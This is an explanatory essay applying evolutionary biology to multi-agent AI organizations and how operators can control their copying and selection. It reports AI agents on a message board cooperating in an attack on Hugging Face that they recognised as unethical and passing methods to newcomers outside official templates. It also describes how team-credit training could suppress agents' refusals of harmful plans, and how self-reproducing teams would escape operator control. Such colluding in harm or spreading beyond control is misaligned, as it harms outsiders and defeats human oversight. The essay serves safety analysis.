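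They also want developers to keep lineage records and to meet conditions before release, such as signed, revocable variants and no unsupervised self-deployment. Most of these are yes-or-no rules rather than measured thresholds. But the lineage records could provide the missing numbers. If developers logged which prompts descended from which and how each team performed, they could use the Price equation to see whether a trait was spreading within teams while making the teams less successful.

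Copying is probably easiest to control now. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will, at least initially, decide which AI systems get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends independent checks and authorization for each update, and records that let people trace and undo it. It also warns that evaluations become harder to trust when the evaluators are changing too. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) argues mathematically that a limit can hold for every individual agent and still fail for the population of its descendants.

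These controls work only on the routes of inheritance that someone has thought to control. An agent's methods can reach later agents through shared notes or skills instead of the official template, much as a transmissible tumour spreads without passing through the germ cells. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed methods to newcomers on their message board, so checking only saved prompts would have missed that route.

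### Alignment without a controller

Emmett Shear, who founded the streaming company Twitch and was briefly chief executive of OpenAI, doubts that control from above will keep working as AI improves. He now runs Softmax, a start-up that studies what it calls organic alignment. He told Core Memory, in *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax*, that the same general principles govern alignment in ant colonies, human teams and the cells of a body.

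In organic alignment, agents come to depend on one another and take on a shared goal, the flourishing of the group. Softmax's *scaling alignment* contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which agents follow a person or a set of rules. According to Softmax, hierarchical alignment breaks down when the person or the rules are wrong, and this becomes more likely as the agents get smarter. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues agree that intelligent parts are harder to control, but describe how biological collectives responded by simplifying their parts.

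Shear remarked online that failures of organic alignment stereotypically look like cancer, while failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. He concedes that in organic alignment every agent has to keep aligning itself and can go wrong at any step. Cells therefore need an immune system as well as a general tendency to cooperate, so his own example includes a form of policing.

Biology supports less of this than Softmax suggests. Softmax says that cells learn to come together into larger organisms, but a body's cells start as clones, and their cooperation evolved over many generations of bodies. An engineer who gathers agents with different goals and hopes they will learn to share one is doing something different. Partnerships between unrelated organisms, such as the ancestor of mitochondria and its host cell, are a closer comparison, but the partners' interests aligned only as they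 began to reproduce together. Bodies also evolved without a designer, so their lack of a controller is weak evidence that engineered systems would do better without one.

Insect colonies show both failures that Shear describes. A worker that lays eggs while the queen is alive resembles a cancer cell, and a termite worker that takes over the nest when a parent dies is more like a successor or a usurper. Organizations that combine a manager with a common aim might therefore have to guard against both.

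Softmax plans to develop its theory by simulating agents that learn in simple game-like worlds. Its first goal is for small groups to learn to align with each other. The groups would then act as larger agents, learn to align at the next scale, and eventually align with people. Softmax's statement of this plan gives no results. A useful test would put equally capable agents in groups with and without a controller, increase their capability, and count how often each arrangement failed.

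### A united organization can do more harm

Even if all these methods worked, the organization could still endanger people outside it. Softmax's *Who we are* claims that the kinds of agents that stay aligned with each other are the kinds that stay aligned with us. The Hugging Face incident counts against this, because agents that cooperated closely joined an attack they recognised as unethical. One incident over several days cannot settle a claim about long-term alignment, but the agents' readiness to help one another evidently made the attack larger.

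Suppressing conflict makes a group better at whatever it is doing, even if that harms others. A tapeworm's cells, for example, cooperate closely, but this doesn't help its host. In the earlier example from Frank's model, policing raised the output of a group with a relatedness of 0.5 by 60%. If a company harms its customers in proportion to its output, the same change would also increase the harm by 60%.

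Methods for suppressing conflict can also remove objections that protect outsiders. Suppose a team scores 1 for completing a plan that harms the public, and one agent blocks the plan. The team scores 0 with that agent and would have scored 1 without it, so the agent's credit is 0 − 1 = −1. Training on this credit would make such refusals rarer. Sanctions could have the same effect if the other agents penalised any agent that delayed the work.

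An operator could answer this by including the harm in the team's score. If the harm counts as −3, the completed plan is worth −2, and blocking it earns a credit of 0 − (−2) = +2. But the operator has to know about the harm and be willing to count it, and the bank in Shen and colleagues' experiment had a financial reason not to count it. A reviewer that answers to someone outside the organization can still object when the operator does not, although it will also slow some plans that would have done no harm.

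## Judging whether a group of agents has become one individual

When the agents in an organization stop competing, it may make more sense to test the organization as a whole than to examine its members one by one. Biologists have proposed several tests for when a group has become a single individual, but these look at different properties, so a group can pass some and fail others. Individuality also comes in degrees, and a group can lose it, as in the major reversions that Patten describes.

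### Reproduction and the share of selection

In Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's test, a group is an individual if parts that used to replicate alone can now do so only within the group. Mitochondria meet this condition. A running subagent also seems to meet it, since it exists only while its organization does, but it never replicated alone and so had no such ability to lose. The test is more informative for prompts. If operators used to copy a prompt from team to team, and it now works only alongside the other prompts in one template, it has become a part in roughly the biological sense.

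Another test measures the share of a population's evolutionary change that comes from selection among groups. *Design for an Individual* (Watson, Levin and Buckley, 2022) describes the philosopher Ellen Clarke's version, in which this share is the group's degree of individuality and rises during a transition.

The share of change attributed to selection between teams depends on how one calculates it. In the earlier example of a debugging skill that helps only its holder, the share is 36% under the Price equation and zero under contextual analysis. Pierrick Bourrat, a philosopher of biology, doubts that there is a right answer. He argues that selection at one level always comes with selection at many others, including levels nobody would regard as real. An observer could sort an operator's agents into teams by the first letter of their names and still calculate a between-team share.

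### Fitness decoupling

The biologist Richard Michod proposed that a group's fitness becomes "decoupled" from that of its members during a transition. At first, the group's fitness is proportional to the average fitness of its members. Later, the members restrain their growth or give up reproduction for the group's benefit, so the group's fitness rises while theirs falls. Michod described this as a transfer of fitness from the members to the group.

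Hammerschmidt and colleagues seemed to observe decoupling in 2014 in *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that forms mats at the surface of a liquid. They imposed a life cycle in which each lineage alternated between cells that stuck together as a mat, like a body, and cells that dispersed and founded new mats, like a germ line. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) compares the 14 lineages that evolved under this regime with 15 ancestral ones. The evolved mats were more likely to persist through one generation in competition with an ancestral strain, but they contained fewer cells. The researchers took the combination of better-performing groups and worse-performing cells as a sign that a transition was under way.

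Bourrat and his co-authors, including Hammerschmidt and Rainey, who both worked on the original experiment, now reject the idea that fitness had decoupled. The experimenters had followed the mats through a whole life cycle but the cells through only part of one, because following the cells for longer was impractical. To see why this matters, suppose each mat grows from one cell, and evolved mats grow more slowly but hold together longer and so leave more new mats per cycle.

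| | Ancestral mats | Evolved mats |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in a full-grown mat | 1,000 | 600 |
| New mats that each mat leaves per cycle | 2 | 3 |
| Mats after five cycles, starting from one | 32 | 243 |
| Cells in those mats | 32,000 | 145,800 |

Someone who counted cells inside a single mat would conclude that the evolved cells had become less fit, since there are 600 of them instead of 1,000. Over whole cycles, however, the evolved cells triple in number each time, exactly as their mats do, while the ancestral cells only double. Bourrat and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a population settles into a stable mix of group sizes, then

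long-term growth rate of the cells = long-term growth rate of the groups

provided that both counts cover the same events over the same period. The two rates could differ only if groups could keep growing or shrinking without limit.

A third way of counting is based on how well the cells would do if they lived alone. For example, Ratcliff and colleagues produced snowflake yeast by selecting baker's yeast for sinking quickly in liquid, which favoured mutants whose cells stay attached after dividing and form branching clusters. Round cells do best alone, but elongated cells do better in a cluster because more of them can pack together. So as clusters improve, their cells become less suited to living alone. Bourrat and colleagues accept that this decline is a useful sign of a tradeoff, but deny that it causes anything. The cells would have become elongated in clusters even if that shape had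 also been best for single cells.

The yeast clusters also gained a way to reproduce, which is stronger evidence of individuality than the change in cell shape. An arm that breaks off starts a new cluster. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, notes that this breakage depends on genes for cell suicide, which the single-celled ancestor already had.

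Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking instead for groups that escape a tradeoff their members cannot escape alone. For example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which damages the enzyme that some cyanobacteria use to take nitrogen from the air. A single cell cannot do both jobs at once, but a chain of cells can if some of them specialise. Escaping a tradeoff is a weaker sign of individuality in AI, because an operator can assemble a team that does so without any evolution. An agent that has just written a program, for instance, may be poor at noticing its own mistakes, and the operator can get around this by adding a second agent with a fresh start.

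### When a group can be said to have one aim

Biologists often describe an animal as if it were trying to maximise its fitness, meaning only that selection tends to produce animals that look designed to do so. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) worked out when the same description is justified for a group. They treated the group as an agent whose strategy is everything the group does and whose aim is to have as many surviving offspring as possible. They then checked whether six links held between this description and changes in gene frequencies.

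| Link | Clonal groups | Competition inside groups fully suppressed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all groups do as well as possible, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups do as well as possible, selection favours no rare new variant | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups fall equally short, no gene is expected to change in frequency | Yes | Yes | No |
| If all groups fall equally short, selection favours at least one possible new variant | Yes | No | No |
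| If groups differ in how well they do, genes change in frequency according to how they go with group success | Yes | Yes | No |
| If no gene is changing and selection would favour no new variant, all groups do as well as possible | Yes | No | No |

The agents that share computing time, described earlier, show how a link can fail. Each leaves 1 + 2*p* − 0.5*z* copies, where *p* is the proportion of sharers in its team and *z* is 1 for a sharer and 0 otherwise. A team does best when all ten members share, and each then leaves 2.5 copies. If one agent in one team stops sharing, it leaves 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 copies, so the non-sharing variant spreads even though every team had been doing as well as it could. If the operator instead divides each team's copies equally, every agent in that team leaves 2.35. The variant then loses to agents in teams where everyone shares, and the link holds again.

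Suppressing competition does not secure all six links. Suppose a team of ten would do better if at least two members adopted a new method, but one member alone makes no difference. A rare variant that uses the method usually has nine unchanged teammates, so selection doesn't favour it, and every team stays below its best. If a team is cloned from a source that has the variant, all ten members have it and the team does better. An operator who wants to improve teams by selection therefore has a reason to start each one from a single source, even after removing all competition inside the teams.

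Gardner and Grafen conclude that selection between groups is not enough to make a group an individual. They also deny that policing is a group adaptation, presumably because it evolves while the members still compete. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* challenges their conditions for group adaptation, arguing that the links between selection and optimization can be understood in two ways, with different implications.

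Gardner and Grafen's model also counted all group members as interchangeable, which does not fit an insect colony. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the model to colonies with one queen and any number of workers that never reproduce. Because only queens leave offspring, all selection is between colonies. If the queen's genes determine everything the colony does, all six links hold. If the workers' genes determine some or all of it, the link between colony success and gene frequencies is guaranteed to be meaningful only when the workers are related to their queen. Otherwise a colony could succeed because of genes that its queen doesn't carry and so cannot pass on.

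An organization that starts all its subagents from a saved template resembles such a colony, with the template in the queen's place. If the subagents' behaviour comes from the template, copying successful organizations also copies what made them succeed. But if the subagents rely on skills they find elsewhere, the operator may copy a template that had little to do with the success.

### Groups that agree about some things

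In some groups, the members' interests coincide on one matter and conflict on another. Some biologists treat such a group as a single superorganism only in the activities that involve no conflict. On this view, an insect colony is an individual when its workers gather food, but not when they decide how much of it to feed to male and female larvae.

Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, found that conflict can also spoil traits that are not contested. In their model, two parties control an organism or group, and each has its own best combination of traits. A mutation spreads if it moves the traits closer to the best combination for the party that controls it. The traits never settle, and when a mutation can change several at once, one that improves a contested trait for one party often disturbs traits that both parties agree about. If there are at least two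 traits, all mutations are equally likely, and the parties are evenly matched, the traits end up on average further from each party's best combination than they would be if the other party got exactly what it wanted. Either party would therefore do better in the long run by giving in, but selection does not favour this because giving in would make that party worse off at the next step.

Modular design removes the problem for uncontested traits because a mutation can then change one trait without affecting the others. The closest counterpart for AI teams is keeping separate instructions in separate files. If one long prompt governs both how an agent shares computing time and how it checks its work, edits that spread because they get the agent more computing time may also make its checks worse. Separate files would limit this only to the extent that the model treats them separately, and changing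 one instruction can affect how a language model follows another.

### Digital cells that form their own groups

In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, Moreno and Ofria (2021) evolved groups of small self-copying programs, which they call cells, on a grid. Cells collected a resource and could use one unit of it to put a daughter on a neighbouring square, destroying any cell already there. The parent either kept the daughter in its own group or expelled it to found a new one. Cells could recognise members of their group, send them messages and give them resources. The researchers made older groups lose the ability to grow and then the ability to collect resources, so that new groups could replace them.

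The study compared four sets of conditions. In two of them, medium-sized round groups collected more resources per cell. In the other two, every cell received the same amount whatever group it was in. One set in each pair also allowed groups to contain smaller groups.

Moreno and Ofria looked for traits typical of higher-level individuals, such as resource sharing, a division of reproductive labour, and cell suicide. In all four conditions, cells inside a group reproduced less than cells at its edge, where a daughter cell is less likely to destroy another member. Cells also gave more to group members than to unrelated neighbours, even when those members were not immediate relatives. This cooperation evolved even when the researchers did not reward groups for a particular size and shape.

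Researchers tested whether a trait was useful by disabling it and letting the altered strain compete with the original. One strain produced new groups inside old ones, which then burst outwards. It won all 20 contests against a version that could not start new groups and all 20 against a version that could not regulate its genes. The same test showed that messages between cells were useful in another strain. A third strain evolved groups with a regular internal pattern, but the test showed no benefit from the pattern. Anyone judging that strain by its appearance would have counted a trait with no measured benefit as evidence of organization.

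The experiment doesn't meet every test for a completed transition. Cells still reproduced one at a time, and Moreno and Ofria measured traits that suggest individuality, not the share of selection acting on groups. They had also given the cells a ready-made way to register as relatives. Still, people who study AI organizations could use similar contests. They could remove messages between agents, or the rule that assigns roles, and see whether the altered organization did worse in competition with an intact copy.

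### Groups that reproduce with outside help

Selection can act on groups only if groups reproduce, but group reproduction is so complicated that it seems to need selection to evolve. *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (Black, Bourrat and Rainey, 2020) proposes that the environment can solve this problem. In its model, cells grow on separate patches of food, and some occasionally disperse to empty patches. *Individuality Through Ecology* explains that the number of cells that disperse from a patch depends on how many are alive at the time. Cells that use up their food too early leave few descendants, so slower growth can evolve. Black, Bourrat and Rainey call this ecological scaffolding, because the patches serve as boundaries and dispersal serves as reproduction, though the cells have no means of their own for either.

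Rainey describes a demonstration with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters put equal mixtures, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they kept the 30 mixtures closest to yellow and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. The mixtures stayed yellow under this selection, even though green cells grew slightly faster. When the experimenters instead chose wells at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds. The bacteria had not evolved any way to keep the balance themselves, so it depended entirely on the experimenters' choices.

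An AI organization held together by its operator's software can be in the same state. The software starts the agents, controls which agents can message each other, and saves the team. If the operator copies successful teams and discards others, the teams face selection, even though the agents did nothing to cause it. Without this selection, the software only holds the group together.

Biologists usually regard a transition as more complete when the group no longer needs its scaffold. The conditions for this are hard to meet. In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2024), Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues modelled patches that each start with *R* units of food. A cell that uses a unit either divides or leaves for an empty patch. When the food runs out, the remaining cells die and the patch refills.

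In the simplest version, each cell has a fixed chance of dividing. Selection changes that chance when patches become smaller, but changes it back once they return to their old size. In a second version, a cell divides with probability *θ* if it is alone and leaves with probability *θ* if it isn't. At *θ* = 0.5, a cell behaves the same whether or not it is alone. At *θ* = 1, a lone cell always divides and one that isn't alone always leaves, so the patch sends out *R*/2 cells and wastes no food.

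In large patches (*R* = 100), cells that start by ignoring one another evolve to *θ* ≈ 0.41. They don't reach 1, because the values in between, around 0.66, do worse. In small patches (*R* = 20), nothing blocks the way and full coordination evolves. If the patches then become large again, the cells stay coordinated, provided the small patches lasted long enough for them to get past the bad range. In general, a scaffolded trait outlasts its scaffold only if three conditions hold:

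- Both the old and the new trait are stable without the scaffold.
- The old trait is unstable with the scaffold.
- The scaffold lasts long enough.

The effect tended to disappear when groups contained many cells, so this route may work mainly for small groups.

The sharing agents fail the first condition. Suppose an operator has bred them by dividing each team's copies equally among its members until everyone shares, and then lets each agent's own success determine its copies again. Whatever its teammates do, an agent that stops sharing then gains 0.5 of a copy and loses only 0.2 because its team has a lower proportion of sharers, so sharing would decline within every team. *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance* reports a model in which cells that help their group took over only when food was scarce and cells also dispersed. A sharp increase in food would let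 selfish mutants displace them.

While an organization still needs its scaffold, whoever runs that software can stop it from reproducing, which is a practical advantage for an operator. A team that began to keep itself together and start copies without the software would be more of an individual by biologists' standards, and it would also be self-spreading AI.

### Humans and their devices

In his 2023 paper, Rainey applies the idea of scaffolding to people. He thinks human groups are very unlikely to become individuals the way insect colonies did, because people would gain too much by breaking burdensome rules. He considers a union between a person and an AI device much easier to bring about.

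People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Devices do not reproduce, but people can copy the contents of one to another. Suppose a law required everyone to carry an AI device and to copy its contents to a device for each child. If the devices affected how many children people had, selection would act on each person and device together. Rainey expects that the person and device would become more dependent on each other until they no longer needed the law. He suggests that inheriting the contents from one parent would work best, based on the example of mitochondria. He also warns that governments or religious groups could interfere with what parents pass on.

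The proposal requires devices to stay different from one another and pass on those differences for generations. Companies now replace their models every few months and send the same updates to millions of people. A child who inherited a parent's settings would probably be using a different model by adulthood. Selection on families would also take decades to have much effect, while companies could change every device at once. So the argument shows how little a scaffold would need to do in principle, but not that people and present devices are becoming one individual.

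Rainey acknowledges that hammers also affect their owners' lives and change over time through use. He thinks AI differs because it can learn from a person and respond immediately. That could make people more dependent on their devices even if the devices never became part of human inheritance.

### Relations among the parts

Watson, Levin and Buckley approach the question by looking at how a group's parts relate to one another. They argue that relatedness cannot explain every transition, since some joined unrelated partners, and doesn't explain how the parts came to interact.

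One requirement is that the best thing for a part to do depends on what the others are doing. For example, if two agents can each write or check, and the team succeeds only if one writes and the other checks, then each agent's best choice depends on what the other does.

| | Second agent writes | Second agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent writes | Fails | Succeeds |
| First agent checks | Succeeds | Fails |

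Neither role is best in itself, so explaining an agent's success requires knowing what its partner does. This pattern is called "exclusive or" in computing, and no weighted sum of the two inputs can separate its successes from its failures. Two agents that just do more together than apart would not qualify. If extra effort by one agent always helps, and helps more when the other also works hard, the group changes how quickly effort spreads but not whether selection favours it.

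This makes reproduction harder to explain, because if a group that needs two roles starts from a single cell, its first members are all alike. Watson and colleagues answer that the members can sort themselves into roles by responding to one another, as cells do during development. They compare the evolution of these responses to the training of a neural network, in which many small changes to connections produce organized behaviour without a central teacher. They suggest that this process could begin before selection acts on groups, and even among unrelated parts. Their evidence for this hypothesis is mainly an analogy between evolution and learning.

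The approach suits AI agents in that they can learn to coordinate without anyone copying them. Ten agents with the same prompt can each read a task list and take an unclaimed job. But passing this test does not show that their interests agree. In the table, both agents want the team to succeed, yet each might want the other to do the checking if checking used more of its budget.

Measures based on information have a similar limit. Krakauer and colleagues proposed in 2020 that something is an individual to the extent that it carries information from its past into its future, so that its present state helps predict its next one. An observer could apply this measure to agents without knowing anything about their reproduction, and might find one individual nested inside another, such as a small team inside a firm. But two agents that fight over the same computing time every day are also predictable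 as a pair, so the measure could identify them as one individual without showing that they are in conflict.

### A one-off swarm and a lasting organization

Suppose an operator starts 1,000 agents to look for faults in a large program. The agents divide the work, exchange messages for two days and deliver a report, and then the operator deletes everything. This swarm isn't an individual in the evolutionary sense, because neither it nor anything in it leaves copies. That is true even if the agents coordinate so closely that nobody could understand the swarm's results by studying one of them. Selection has not shaped the swarm to pursue an aim, so any aim it has comes from the agents' training, their instructions and what happened during those two days.

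The message board in the Hugging Face incident was close to this case. The group resembled an organism in that some members sacrificed themselves, but METR did not establish that the board, or any arrangement of agents on it, left successors. If later agents had inherited the group's methods, selection could have acted on those methods even though the group was gone.

Suppose a firm has a purchasing organization made up of six AI agents, a manager and five specialists. Every morning, the firm's software restarts all six from stored copies, and nothing that happened the day before changes those copies. Restarting the members maintains the organization, much as replacing skin cells maintains a body, but it doesn't reproduce the organization. The organization may last for years, but because there is only one and it has no descendants, there is no selection among organizations.

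If the firm opens branches from the stored copies, improves some and closes those that do badly, selection acts on the branches. The agents in a branch cannot compete to change what the next branch inherits, so the stored prompts meet Gardner and Grafen's condition that competition be fully suppressed. If all six agents' prompts spread only as a set, it is reasonable to treat the set as one individual.

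| Test | One-off swarm | Branches restarted from stored copies |
|---|---|---|
| Parts reproduce only with the whole | Nothing reproduces | Yes for the stored prompts, no for the model |
| Selection acts mainly on groups | No | Yes for the stored prompts, if the firm copies some branches more than others |
| The group can be treated as maximising its own success | Not on grounds of selection | Approximately, for what the stored prompts control |
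| The best role depends on what others do | Possibly | Possibly |
| The group can reproduce without outside software | No | No |

The judgment changes if the agents also keep a shared file of notes that survives the restart, because notes can spread within a branch without helping the branch. The model is also not part of the individual, since how much it is used hardly depends on one firm's branches.

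Even the stored prompts could contain conflicting goals. The firm might have told one specialist to minimise prices and another to avoid unreliable suppliers, then copied the set anyway because it did better than the alternatives. Selection among branches would remove the conflict only if a version without it appeared and the firm copied that version more often.
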